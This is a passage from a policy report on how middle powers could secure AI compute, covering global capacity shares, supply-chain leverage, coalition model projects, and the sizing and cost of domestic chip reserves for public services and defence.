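In a 2025 essay, Leicht expected the Emirates to have about 2 million H100-equivalents through 2026 and perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of world supply. The first phase of OpenAI's site in Abu Dhabi, due this year, is 200 megawatts. At the ratio of computing power to electricity that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI's data centres in 2025, that is about 180,000 H100-equivalents, or somewhat more with newer chips. This is less than 1 per cent of the 20 million that companies had bought worldwide by the end of 2025. Leicht's figure is about eleven times the capacity of this first phase, though the Emirates also have other data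 centres. If the world total tripled again in 2026, 2 million would be only about 3 per cent of it.

Leicht also expected the EU's gigafactories and France's larger projects to make up about 2 per cent of world compute in early 2027. The gigafactories will not be ready by then. The EU has promised up to five, each with about 100,000 chips, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues reported in June that construction had not begun. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that the chipmaker Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's own AI chips in one quarter of 2026, more than all five gigafactories would contain.

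Private companies are building more in Europe than the EU is. Europe 2031 projects that the continent, including the UK, will have about 2 gigawatts of AI capacity by the end of 2026 and almost 21 by 2031, more than a third of it in France. It puts Europe's present share of world capacity at about 5 per cent. But if world capacity grows 2.2-fold this year, 2 gigawatts would be about 3 per cent of the total by December. The true figure may be higher, because Europe 2031 doesn't count AI chips in ordinary cloud data centres.

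The table compares plans with world capacity now and in 2031, if every announced project is built.

| | Operating | Announced | Plans as a share of world capacity in early 2026 | Plans as a share of the 2031 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | First 200 MW of Stargate due in 2026 | 5 GW | 17% | 1.4% |
| India | No AI total available | 5 GW | 17% | 1.4% |
| South Korea | No major known AI cluster in June 2026 | 4 GW | 13% | 1.1% |
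| Canada | No AI total available | 3.6 GW | 12% | 1.0% |
| Europe, including the UK | About 2 GW by the end of 2026 | Almost 21 GW by 2031 | 70% | 5.7% |

The UK's share of AI capacity is hard to separate out because its 2 gigawatts of data centres at the end of 2025 included ordinary ones that store files and run websites. Europe 2031 forecasts at least one British AI site above 500 megawatts by 2031. The government's "AI Growth Zones" offer cheaper electricity and faster planning, and aim to bring grid connections forward by up to five years. Judging by the Carnegie model, the faster connections are the most valuable part of the offer.

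India, Canada, South Korea and the Emirates would together have just under 5 per cent of global compute capacity by 2031, although each looks powerful when measured against today's total. That is about the share one major oil producer had of the oil market. The four would have to act together to have that producer's weight, but Canada and South Korea are American allies with little reason to withhold compute from American companies, and India wants to attract foreign operators with a tax holiday.

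Europe as a whole could reach 5 per cent on current plans. Europe 2031 also sketches a more ambitious policy that would give Europe 15 per cent. That would take about 55 gigawatts by 2031, 34 gigawatts more than companies and governments have announced. The sites that make up the 5 per cent belong to many owners in many countries, so no European government could shut them all down.

### Cheaper sources of leverage

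Europe already has an important position in the chip supply chain because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the most advanced chips. Europe 2031 estimates that about 700 EUV machines could produce 390 to 430 gigawatts of AI compute between 2026 and 2031 if half of their capacity went to AI chips, an average of more than half a gigawatt per machine. Buying and housing one machine's share of those chips could cost about $25 billion, judging by the prices Leicht uses for a joint allied project. Withholding a few machines could remove as much future compute as closing several very large data centres, but the effect would take years to appear because installed machines would keep working.

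ASML's position has brought Europe little so far. In *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj argues that it gave the Dutch almost no real influence in negotiations over export controls and brought them more American pressure. The United States can retaliate through trade, finance and military protection. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht calls restricting ASML's exports a "desperation move" that may not be in the Netherlands' or the EU's own interest. But those negotiations did not concern access to AI models, and a government might do better with a narrower request than with a general threat.

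South Korea makes much of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and Japan makes chip-making equipment. Chatham House recommends that countries find one or two such specialities, block foreign takeovers of the companies in them, and offer those companies' products to AI developers in exchange for long-term access to models. Winter-Levy thinks positions like these are valuable in almost every future and most valuable when AI is most dangerous to middle powers. That is an advantage over domestic compute, which helps most when open-weight models are nearly as good as the best ones.

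Governments can easily overestimate their control over these companies. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements and compare where companies have their headquarters with where they produce. Swiss companies hold nine positions, but only one is on Swiss territory. Vietnam has four on its territory, but its own companies hold only one. They warn that neither a headquarters nor a factory by itself gives a government control. They also find that national strategies tend to overlook less visible links such as materials, packaging and networking hardware.

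Forethought suggests that, at a much later stage, the countries supplying chips could ask for a "kill switch" that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access to AI. Washington would be very unlikely to agree, and the proposal mainly shows how hard it is to ensure that a much stronger country keeps a promise.

Using AI heavily is another possible source of leverage, because a large group of customers gives a developer a reason to lobby for foreign access. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Adoption is worthwhile even if it brings no leverage, because it makes firms and public services more productive. But it also makes the country more dependent on the developer, and customers have less influence while chips are scarce, so adoption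 is weak protection against a cut-off.

Governments could also buy stakes in AI companies. Leicht describes the leading developers as trillion-dollar companies, so 1 per cent of one would cost around $10 billion, about as much as 200 megawatts of chips and buildings at the prices used above. A stake would give the government part of the company's profits, which could help if automation reduces revenue from wage taxes, but almost no say over who can use the models. American rules on foreign investment would make a controlling stake difficult to buy.

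Closer relations with China would give a country an alternative supplier, but mainly of models. Chinese companies already publish strong open-weight models, and Brookings notes that China is strong in robotics and industrial automation. China can't yet replace American chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that its production of AI chips will reach only 1 to 2 per cent of the American level in 2026. A country that moved closer to China could lose access to American technology long before China could replace it.

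Even suspected ties to China can jeopardize access to American models. Leicht expects Washington to examine such ties before it lets foreign firms use its most sensitive models. In the same interview, the host, Tom Reed, mentioned a Wired report that Anthropic's decision to give Mythos to the South Korean company SK Telecom had partly prompted the June directive, because officials claimed that SK Telecom had links to China. If the report is right, suspicion of one foreign customer contributed to everyone else losing access.

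### Pooling compute among allies

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want the United States to lead a coalition of democracies that build data centres together. Canada could offer hydropower, Australia solar power, and northern Europe a cool climate and renewable energy. Fast-track approval across the group would speed up investment. The United States would benefit because it is running short of grid capacity, and its partners would gain investment and some influence. But the plan would do little to protect those partners from Washington, because the United States would still control the most important chips and models.

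Others want middle powers to build their own frontier models together. Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that the compute European and other partners have, plan to build or could readily add would probably be enough to produce frontier models in the next few years, but that keeping up with the frontier would probably require much more investment. Governments would also have to persuade or compel data centre owners to give up capacity that other customers already use.

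*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), written days after the June directive, gives the most detailed estimate of the cost. Leicht proposes that a coalition spend about $500 billion over four years on a single company, run like an American developer but financed mostly by governments. The company would need about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-generation chips and five to six gigawatts of data-centre power.

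| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Chips and secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Measures to keep voters, industry and host regions on side | $80 billion |
| Staff, including researchers hired from American developers | $65 billion |
| Rented compute and existing public supercomputers | $25 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
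| American AI agents for writing code | $3 billion |

Leicht stresses that these are guesses about the order of magnitude. The compute estimate may already be too low, since five to six gigawatts after four years would only equal what some forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic each to have by the end of 2026. A project without hundreds of millions of users would need less compute for inference, which would offset part of the shortfall, but it would also have to keep up with companies that are adding compute every year. Brookings expects Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to spend over $700 billion in 2026, and thinks no group of middle powers could match that spending.

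The project would also need American chips, which Washington could refuse to sell. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which the coalition would threaten to restrict supplies of EUV machines, raw materials and perhaps memory chips if the United States stopped the sales. This might work because the coalition would ask for little and because Nvidia, which would lose customers and supplies, has influence in Washington. But the members would be using their best leverage to protect the project, so they could not also use it to secure access to American models.

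The coalition would also have to stay together. Leicht thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely founders, and doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would risk their relations with Washington. The United States could offer one member data centres and exemptions from export controls in return for leaving. To prevent this, members would commit money at the start that they couldn't take back. Leicht calls the project unlikely, but argues that a smaller version would be worse than none, because a company several months behind the frontier would be unnecessary unless Washington restricted the best models, and wouldn't help if it did.

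guywj proposes a cheaper first step. Middle powers would form a coalition to bargain for access with their combined strengths, such as Dutch machines, Korean memory, Canadian and Norwegian energy and German industrial data. If that failed, the same coalition could go on to build its own model. Both plans depend on members resisting separate American offers, and the first would test whether they can do so before they borrow $500 billion. The test would have a price, because Leicht estimates that a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion to the cost of the larger project.

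## Keeping essential public services running on domestic capacity

To keep AI working in its hospitals and benefits offices, a country needs chips, a model that nobody abroad can switch off, and a decision made in advance about which tasks come first. It does not need its own frontier model or leverage over a foreign developer. Setting those priorities costs the least of the three and determines how many chips to buy.

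### Choosing the services

Leicht gives three reasons for running a task on domestic compute: the data is confidential, a short interruption would cause harm, or the answer is needed quickly. These reasons can serve as tests for deciding which tasks to run at home.

The sensitivity of a ministry's data determines who may run the machines that process it. A request has to be decrypted before a model can process it, so a ministry that holds the keys to its stored files still exposes whatever it sends to a model to the operator. For confidential work, the ministry needs an operator beyond the reach of foreign courts or hardware that hides the text from the operator. Work that can wait doesn't need spare capacity, even if it is confidential.

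How much capacity a government should reserve for a service depends on the harm an interruption would cause. To judge that, officials should ask how long staff could do the work by hand and what would go wrong after that. The answers change over time, because an office that has let its clerks go can't return to paper forms within a week. The government would therefore have to ask these questions again every year or so.

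How quickly a task needs an answer determines where the computer must be. If it needs one within a few milliseconds, the computer must be in the same building.

A government should also check what else the service depends on. A hospital that keeps its patient records in an American cloud would gain little from a domestic model if a cut-off also blocked access to the records. Moving the records might be a better use of the money.

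The table applies the tests to five civilian services. The entries are judgments, and they would differ between countries.

| Service | Sensitivity of the data | Harm if the AI stops | Speed needed | Sensible arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | Very high | Delays within hours, worse if staff have lost the manual routine | Seconds | Domestic operator with a guaranteed share of capacity |
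| Power grid | High, since the data show weak points | Small for paperwork, severe if controllers rely on its forecasts | Minutes for planning, milliseconds for protection | Small models inside the control centre |
| Payments | High | Severe within minutes if fraud checks fail | Under a second | Small models beside the payment system, larger ones for investigations |
| Tax and benefits | High | Small for days, severe once a payment date passes | Hours | Domestic operator, with work that can queue |
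| Cyber defence | High, since the data include unrepaired flaws | Severe, above all in a crisis | Minutes | The best model available, with a domestic fallback |

Health care is the most widely supported case for domestic compute. Even Alderson, who doubts most arguments for British data centres, suggests that the law could require health data to stay in the country, including when AI processes them, though such needs would be a tiny share of total demand. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* (2025) adds that data on finance, nuclear power and national security may be too sensitive to send abroad.

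In 2018 the Reserve Bank of India ordered companies to store payments data in the country. The consulting firm BCG credits the order with creating steady demand for Indian data centres, whose capacity grew about 66 per cent faster than the world average between 2018 and 2025. Such a rule brings in data centres and helps investigators who need the records, but it doesn't stop a foreign government from ordering a foreign company to switch off its servers in India.

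Tax and benefits offices handle personal data on almost everyone. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* argues that outsiders cannot see how government AI systems store and process such data, whether ministries build or buy the systems. Running the model domestically doesn't solve that problem, but it lets the office keep the exact version that assessed a claim and run it again when the claimant appeals, which is difficult if a foreign developer has withdrawn that version.

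Cyber defence is poorly suited to relying on domestic models. Using a slightly older model does more harm there than in any other civilian task, because attackers may have a newer one. A domestic model can search government software for flaws if access to foreign models is cut off, but in normal times defenders should use whichever model finds the most.

The British government's AI Opportunities Action Plan proposed sovereign, domestic and international tiers of compute. Confidentiality and urgency can help decide which tier a task belongs in. Work that is both confidential and urgent belongs in the sovereign tier, work that meets only one condition can often go to a commercial data centre in the country, and everything else can use the best service on the world market. The Tony Blair Institute says the open question is how much of each tier Britain needs.

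### Whether distance slows the answers

Alderson compared the speed argument for domestic compute with real delays. Anthropic's Opus models take between 1.6 and 3.6 seconds to produce the first word of an answer. A signal takes about 80 milliseconds to travel from Britain to the American east coast and back, 10 to 20 milliseconds to the European mainland, and around 200 to Asia. For a British user, crossing the Atlantic therefore accounts for 2 to 5 per cent of the wait for the first word.

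AI agents call a model many times in one job, so the delay from reaching servers overseas adds up, but the time the model takes to generate its replies adds up faster. vLLM (2026), an open-source project whose software runs models on servers, describes a public set of recorded coding jobs in which the median session has 43 turns and the median reply is 444 tokens. Generating those replies takes five and a half minutes at about 58 tokens a second, the speed in one of vLLM's tests, while 43 trips across the Atlantic add three and a half seconds.

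A nearby data centre can easily be slower than a distant one if it is short of chips. *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, found that the wait for the first token is especially sensitive to bursts of traffic. When agents start several helpers at once, each helper begins with text the server has not processed before, and the queue lengthens. In *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis treats a wait of up to ten seconds as acceptable in its slowest class of commercial service.

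Live speech is the main exception. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) gives the example of an OpenAI voice system that listens and talks at the same time, so users notice any delay. An emergency telephone line with an AI interpreter would be similarly sensitive to delay, but a data centre in a neighbouring country would usually be near enough.

Large language models are too slow for the most urgent tasks, wherever they run. Equipment that disconnects a faulty power line acts within about a tenth of a second, long before even a model in the next room could begin its reply. Grid operators and card networks make this kind of decision with small, specialised programs on their own premises. The need for speed is therefore a reason to use computers on site or to avoid language models altogether, and it hardly ever justifies a national data centre.

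The speed each user needs strongly affects how many chips the reserve must hold. A chip produces more in total when it processes many users' requests together, but each user then gets slower responses. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis tested, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut the chip's total output from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200. At that ratio, a ministry that wants responses ten times faster may need about thirty times as many chips to produce the same total output.

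### How many chips the services need

The basic calculation takes two steps:

- chips = peak output tokens per second ÷ output tokens per second per chip
- megawatts = chips × kilowatts per chip ÷ 1,000

Suppose 500,000 officials each use 200,000 output tokens a day, or 100 billion in total. That averages about 1.16 million tokens a second. Demand is higher in office hours, so the planner assumes a peak of three times the average, or about 3.5 million tokens a second. If one chip produces 1,000 tokens a second and needs 2 kilowatts, the government needs about 3,500 chips and 7 megawatts of power.

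The peak factor is a less conservative assumption than it looks. Fitting a day's work into eight hours already makes peak demand three times the average, before allowing for busier periods such as Monday morning. Agents that work through the night would lower the factor.

Measurements from 2026 allow a better estimate. *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* reports SemiAnalysis' May test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large Chinese open-weight model, on Nvidia's GB300 chips. Each chip handled 6,182 tokens a second while giving each user 27 a second, or about 20 words. Eight ninths of the 6,182 tokens were text that users sent in, so each chip's output was about 690 tokens a second. Figures on SemiAnalysis' comparison page for the two chips imply that a GB300 needs about 2.1 kilowatts, including its share of the surrounding equipment. With these numbers, the example needs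 about 5,100 chips and 11 megawatts, 50% more than the first estimate.

Even this assumes that officials send in a few pages and get back one, whereas an agent sends its whole history back to the model at every turn. As a result, the median request in the recorded coding jobs has 142,000 tokens of input and only 444 of output, according to vLLM. The server can avoid reprocessing more than 96 per cent of that history by keeping it from the previous turn, but this uses a great deal of memory. For agents, it is safer to count the sessions that a chip can serve at once.

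Estimating the capacity needed requires knowing how many sessions run at the same time. By *Little's law*, a basic result about queues, this number equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average duration. *A Techno-Economic Framework for Cost Modeling and Revenue Opportunities* (2026) uses the law to estimate how many chips a mobile network would need to sell AI services. In the civil-service example, each official's 200,000 output tokens a day are roughly ten agent sessions of median length. If half a million officials each start ten sessions over an eight-hour day, an average of 174 sessions start every second. If each session lasts ten minutes, about 100,000 are running at any time.

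In vLLM's tests, twelve GB300 chips served 256 sessions on DeepSeek V4 Pro, or about 21 per chip. Sixteen chips served only 48 sessions on Kimi K3, a larger open-weight model from Moonshot AI, or 3 per chip. The table shows the resulting needs, followed by the needs with ten and a hundred times as much agent use.

| Agents running at the peak | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (one for every five officials) | 4,700 chips, 10 MW | 33,000 chips, 70 MW |
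| 1 million (two for each official) | 47,000 chips, 100 MW | 330,000 chips, 700 MW |
| 10 million (twenty for each official) | 470,000 chips, 1 GW | 3.3 million chips, 7 GW |

Any middle power could run the workload in the first row. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, it takes about a hundredth of the gigawatt that Leicht recommends for a bargain with a developer. The workload in the last row, on the same model, would use half as much electricity as all of Britain's data centres could draw at the end of 2025.

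Few offices have reached even the first row. *Photons = Tokens (2026)* estimates that people worldwide used an average of about 125 tokens each per day in 2024, about a paragraph of text. At the prices vLLM uses for Anthropic's Opus 5, the sessions in the example would cost about $4,800 per official per year. SemiAnalysis reports that the median business customer of Ramp, a payments company, spends $136 per employee on AI, while one at the 90th percentile spends about $7,300.

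But use can grow fast. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* found that firms in the top tenth by usage generate 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January. A government that adopts agents as eagerly as those firms would outgrow the first row within a few years, so it should design a site it can extend.

Other measurements give quite different answers. In the AA-AgentPerf benchmark, which replays shorter requests averaging 27,000 input tokens, Nvidia reports 57.5 agents per GB300 chip on DeepSeek V4 Pro at a lower speed. That would cut the first row to about 1,700 chips. The same benchmark gives 61,400 agents per megawatt, but Artificial Analysis counts only the chips' own electricity use, leaving out cooling, networking and other processors. A building sized from that figure would have less than half the power it needs. Planners should run the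 chosen model on a sample of their own files before ordering anything.

Better hardware will reduce these numbers. In a later comparison, Nvidia measured up to 30 times as much throughput per megawatt on its new Vera Rubin system as on the GB300, at 160 tokens a second per user. The gain is probably smaller at ordinary speeds, since the GB300's output falls steeply as the speed per user rises. Only countries that can still buy American chips will benefit.

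Two other adjustments raise the number of chips needed. The formula counts only working chips, so a reserve also needs spares to cover those under repair. It also assumes one site. If a government wants either of two sites to be able to carry the whole load alone, it has to buy twice as many chips.

### Which models to run

An open-weight model is the simplest choice, because the government can store a copy and run it on machines that never connect to the internet. Since the government must supply the chips, model size matters more than it would for a customer who pays by the token. Kimi K3 needs seven times as many chips per session as DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a government might reserve Kimi K3 for cyber defence and give most officials the smaller model. MiniMax M3, which is smaller still, served 24 agent sessions on two chips in vLLM's tests, at a hardware cost of $4.52 an hour. A hospital or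 grid control centre could run that setup in its own server room for about $40,000 a year.

All three models are Chinese. Running them on disconnected machines keeps the data at home, but it doesn't show whether the developer trained in a political slant or a tendency to write insecure code. A ministry would have to test for both, and could still miss a well-hidden fault. American alternatives include OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which Artificial Analysis has also chosen for its benchmark.

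France and Canada have their own AI developers. Sacra's *Governments Invest $100B In Sovereign AI* puts the French company Mistral's annualised revenue at $400 million by February 2026, from open-weight models, private installations and support for industry and governments. It gives a 2025 revenue figure of $240 million for Cohere, a Canadian company that has also expanded into Europe. A domestic developer can repair and adapt its model during a cut-off, but nobody will do this for a downloaded model unless the state employs people with the skill. Mistral and Cohere are still foreign suppliers to the other middle powers, though the French and Canadian governments have so far given less cause for worry than Washington.

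The last option is to run a closed model under licence on local hardware. S&P Global notes that a vendor can suspend or revoke a commercial software licence, either by choice or because a government compels it. If that happens, a service that needs a key from the developer at every startup ends at the first restart, while a fully disconnected one may keep running, though the ministry could be breaking the licence. Sellers describe both arrangements as "sovereign", and Stanford HAI's *Sovereignty for Sale* calls the resulting market varied and difficult to parse.

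The table shows what would probably still work if the United States stopped supplying models, updates and chips to a country that has its own operator and engineers.

| Model | After one day | After six months | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | Everything | Everything, and newer open models if other countries still publish them | The service runs on fewer chips, and the newest models may be too large for them |
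| Domestic | Everything | Everything, with repairs and updates from the developer | Depends on whether the developer still has chips for training |
| Closed, licensed, connected | Perhaps nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Closed, licensed, disconnected | Everything, and at first the best model of the four | Works without updates, perhaps without legal permission | Open-weight models have overtaken it |

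Leicht estimates that open-weight models are less than a year behind the frontier, so a disconnected licence is most useful in a short emergency, like the restriction of June 2026. A government that can get one could run the licensed model alongside an open model and switch to the open one when it catches up.

A frozen model also goes out of date when, for example, parliament changes a tax rate. Officials can include the new rules with each request, which works well enough for a page of rules but takes a lot of compute for a whole tax code. A domestic team with a few spare chips could also retrain the model on the new law.

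Hardware may become outdated faster than the models. On the AA-AgentPerf benchmark, Nvidia's previous-generation H200 served 1.4 agents per chip, while the GB300 served 57.5. The real gap is probably somewhat smaller, because Nvidia tuned the newer system while Artificial Analysis set up the older one. Still, a ministry with a reserve of H200s would need tens of thousands of them for the first row of the sizing table, so it would do better to run a smaller model.

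### Using the reserve in normal times

With the peak factor of 3, a reserve sized for the busiest hour leaves two thirds of its capacity unused on average. The easiest way to use that capacity is to move work that can wait into quieter hours. If half of the government's requests, such as checking tax returns, can run at any hour, the other half peaks at one and a half times the old average demand, and the deferred work fits around it. The government then needs half as many chips and keeps each one busy twice as long.

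A state can also rent out the computing capacity its public services aren't using. *A Techno-Economic Framework for Cost Modeling and Revenue Opportunities* models a similar arrangement for mobile operators, in which chips handle phone traffic first and run language models for paying customers when traffic is low. A state could sell its spare hours at a discount, under contracts that let it take the chips back at short notice.

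When a state rents out its reserve compute, the choice of tenants matters more than the price. If foreign access were cut off, domestic firms would lose their foreign models at the same time as the ministries, so a bank that rented part of the reserve would need it most on the day the state reclaimed it. Researchers who train models make better tenants because they can save their progress, stop, and resume weeks later.

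Taking the chips back has to be quick, so the state should keep the emergency model on local storage. The weights of DeepSeek V4 Pro come to about 800 gigabytes even when compressed, and the usual download site may be unreachable. General-purpose chips also help because, as SemiAnalysis points out, an operator can switch them between kinds of work hour by hour by changing software, whereas the proportion of specialised chips is fixed when they are ordered. Regular drills would show whether a hospital's software works with the fallback model, since instructions that suit one model often give worse results on another.

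When demand for compute still exceeds supply, someone has to decide which services wait. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a study of how civilians could lose control over military AI, argues that the people and agents using a system must not be able to reclassify their own priority. The same danger exists in a civil service, because a priority ranking is useless if every department certifies its own work as critical. Ministers could approve the ranking before a shortage, give each service a fixed minimum of compute, and require a named official outside the departments to sign any change.

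The operator can also get more output from the reserve by slowing responses to each user. In SemiAnalysis' May test, a GB300 handled 79 per cent more tokens when each user got 13 a second instead of 27. The slower rate is still about ten words a second, faster than most people read. If only a fifth of officials do essential work, cutting off the rest frees far more capacity. In the example, that fifth needs fewer than 1,000 chips on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

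### What it costs

SemiAnalysis estimates the full cost of owning and running a GB300 at $2.65 an hour for a large operator. At that rate, the 4,700 chips in the first row of the sizing table cost about $110 million a year, or about $220 per official. Running Kimi K3 would cost about $770 million a year. A small, well-guarded site in a country with expensive electricity would cost more, and a second site would double the cost. If officials use the chips only during office hours, about $73 million of the $110 million pays for idle time.

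The premium for sovereignty is the difference in cost between running an open-weight model at home and renting the same model from an efficient operator abroad. It consists mostly of the cost of idle chips, guards, spare parts and engineers. vLLM instead compares the cost of hardware with Opus 5's prices, which also have to pay for Anthropic's research, and it acknowledges that the comparison leaves out quality. It calculates that the DeepSeek workload would cost 106 times as much at those prices and the Kimi workload 14.6 times as much. If the chips are idle two thirds of the time, those figures fall to about 35 and 5.

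The largest cost of a reserve may be lost staff time, which may never appear in the budget. A government that has paid for a reserve will be tempted to make officials use it for everything, to show that it is well used. If an official costs $80,000 a year and a weaker model saves 1 per cent less of the working day than the best one would, the loss across 500,000 officials is $400 million a year, nearly four times the cost of the chips.

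To avoid this, a government can let most staff use the best foreign models for ordinary work and send only the protected tasks to the reserve. It would then need software that can move tasks between models, and regular tests comparing the foreign and reserve models on real cases. In SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan*, Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting recommends a similar approach for businesses, with domestic hosting where appropriate, open-weight and smaller specialist models, and systems that can switch providers. Magimay says this brings "operational sovereignty, but not strategic sovereignty", since the most capable models remain under foreign control.

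A weakness of the mixed approach is that staff who work with a better model every day will not know how the fallback behaves, and their department will put off updating it. Using the fallback daily for the protected tasks keeps at least the teams that do them in practice.

### What governments have built

Several governments have bought or funded compute, mostly for researchers and start-ups. The EU's EuroHPC programme runs LUMI in Finland and Leonardo in Italy, and BCG praises both because researchers, small firms and public agencies can book time on them now. Booked time suits research, but a hospital needs a service that runs around the clock, which is a different kind of operation even on identical chips. The software company VIDIZMO reports that EuroHPC's call for the much larger gigafactories closed on 12 November 2026, with up to seven sites due to be chosen in early 2027 and to begin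 operating within about 18 months after that.

Britain has a £1.1 billion AI sovereignty plan, including £750 million for a national supercomputer and domestic chips. The plan followed a warning from members of parliament that the government "may not be able to count on its allies" for critical technology. An earlier British programme would expand the computing power available to researchers twentyfold by 2030. Canada has set aside C$2 billion over five years, including up to C$1 billion for public supercomputing and up to C$700 million for commercial data centres.

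India has gone furthest in making chips cheap to rent. Its national mission charges less than a dollar an hour for them, and BCG reports that an addition in March 2026 brought the total to 62,000. The mission has also given one company 4,096 H100 chips to train an Indian-language model. The blogger vkambati writes in *The Sovereign Inference Gap* that government platforms offer Indian-language AI to the whole population, but that no domestic company serves models to users at large scale. Indian developers can train a model on the public pool but may have to rent foreign servers to run it.

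France has worked more on the legal side. Its security label for clouds covers sensitive data, while the Indian pool addresses the supply of chips. A ministry that wanted its services to survive a cut-off would need both, along with the ranking of users and the drills, which cost little but which none of these programmes has emphasised.

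## Military and intelligence workloads

A defence ministry can plan its AI much as a tax office does, by choosing the tasks, a model and enough chips. But it also has to hide the work from foreign spies, and an enemy may try to destroy the data centre. Much of its data, such as satellite images, may come from an ally that can stop sending it.

### What armed forces use AI for

Satellites, drones and intercepted messages give intelligence agencies far more material than analysts can read, so agencies use software to select what analysts should review. Language models now do part of this work. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, lists intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the American government's uses of Claude, the company's family of models. The Chatham House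 paper *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026) adds targeting and the direction of forces in the field. Armies also use AI for logistics and office work. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its 3 million staff access to models from several companies, including Google, OpenAI and xAI.

In Ukraine, according to Bego, AI in weapons mainly helps drone pilots lock on to a target and get round Russian jamming. That software has to run on the drone, since pilots need it most when they have lost contact. A national data centre might help engineers train it, but plays no part during the flight. The military case for domestic compute therefore rests mostly on the analysis and planning behind the front.

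### Networks without an internet connection

Intelligence agencies keep their most secret material on *air-gapped* networks, which have no connection to the internet. To use a model there, an agency needs a copy of the weights on its own machines, and someone has to carry in every update. An air gap doesn't stop every attack. Breaking Defense's *Joint Ukraine-NATO training and analysis team gets classified, AI-enabled Google Cloud* (2025) notes that the United States and Israel are widely believed to have used thumb drives to get the Stuxnet virus into Iran's closed nuclear sites.

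Governments usually run separate networks for different levels of secrecy. In the United States, Google Cloud's air-gapped system has separate authorisations for secret and top-secret data. A ministry can't use chips on its secret network to relieve a busy unclassified one, so it has to provide enough capacity for peak demand on each network and pay for idle machines on all of them.

The people who maintain classified AI systems need security clearances, which can take months to obtain. This requirement rules out most of a foreign supplier's engineers. A small country may have enough money for a classified system but too few cleared specialists to maintain it.

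Unlike most civilian offices, forces near the front also need equipment that keeps working if they lose their connection to headquarters.

### Who supplies middle powers

Many allied governments buy isolated systems from American companies. On 24 November 2025, Google Cloud (2025) announced a multi-million-dollar contract with NATO's communications agency for an air-gapped cloud. The cloud will serve a joint NATO–Ukrainian centre in Bydgoszcz, Poland, which will have up to 74 staff and studies the lessons of the war with Russia. It includes Google's Gemini models and machine translation, though it may lack some features of the online version. Britain's Ministry of Defence signed a similar deal with Google some months earlier, according to Computer Weekly's *Google wins multimillion-pound contract to supply sovereign cloud services to Nato*.

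NATO's operational command has also chosen Maven, an American military intelligence system from Palantir. The centre in Poland is small, but NATO wants it to lead the alliance's move to secure cloud computing, so other parts of the alliance may later adopt the same suppliers.

A shared system costs each member less than a national one, but the members have to agree on its rules. In a June 2025 report quoted by Breaking Defense, RUSI found that conflicting European regulations were slowing cloud adoption across NATO, and that members disagreed on what a "sovereign" cloud was. Two countries that certify their systems under different definitions may struggle to exchange data even if both systems came from Google.

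Some middle powers have strong defence-AI companies. Bego names Germany's Helsing, Portugal's Tekever and Finland's ICEYE, which operates radar satellites. By some estimates, venture-backed defence start-ups in Europe and the United States raised $7.7 billion between January and October 2025, more than double the total for 2024. Investment in defence technology is still about three times as high in the United States as in all European NATO countries combined. Phenomenal World (2026) describes how Britain uses a public fund, the National Security Strategic Investment Fund, to build a venture-capital market for AI with both civilian and military uses.

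These companies do not seem to need much compute at home. South Korea, which exports weapons to Asia, Europe and the Middle East, had no major known AI cluster in June 2026. According to several reports that Bego cites, Ukrainian AI and drone systems routinely outperform Western ones because Ukraine can test them in battle and change them quickly. But a company that makes good drones does not necessarily make a language model that can read thousands of intercepted messages. A defence ministry that needs such a model has the same choice of models as the civil service.

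### When an ally withholds support

On 5 March 2025, days after President Trump and President Zelensky argued in the Oval Office, American officials confirmed that the United States had paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine. An American agency also suspended Ukraine's access to its portal for commercial satellite images. *Ukrainian forces lose access to Maxar satellite imagery via the US* (Haworth, Pshemyskiy et al., 2025) quotes an American official as saying that Washington had scaled back support for attacks but was still sharing defensive intelligence. That is hard to reconcile with a New York Times report, relayed in Meduza's *U.S. pause on intelligence sharing with Ukraine* (2025), that the pause also affected information Ukraine used to warn of Russian drones and missiles. According to Just Security, these warnings give Ukraine time to activate air defences, move equipment and send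 civilians to shelter.

Domestic compute can protect the analysis of intelligence, but not its collection. Ukrainian soldiers reported that battlefield software that relied on satellite images had become unusable, according to Euromaidan Press (2025). The images had stopped arriving, so Ukraine would have had the same problem even if it had owned every chip involved.

Ukraine still had images from other suppliers, and the pause lasted less than a week. DW (2025) reported that on 11 March, after talks in Saudi Arabia, Ukraine accepted a proposal for a 30-day truce and the United States agreed to resume support. The pause coincided with this concession, but Ukraine was also under other pressures, including a halt to military aid. The Kyiv Independent (2026) writes that the Trump administration has used intelligence as leverage against Ukraine several times.

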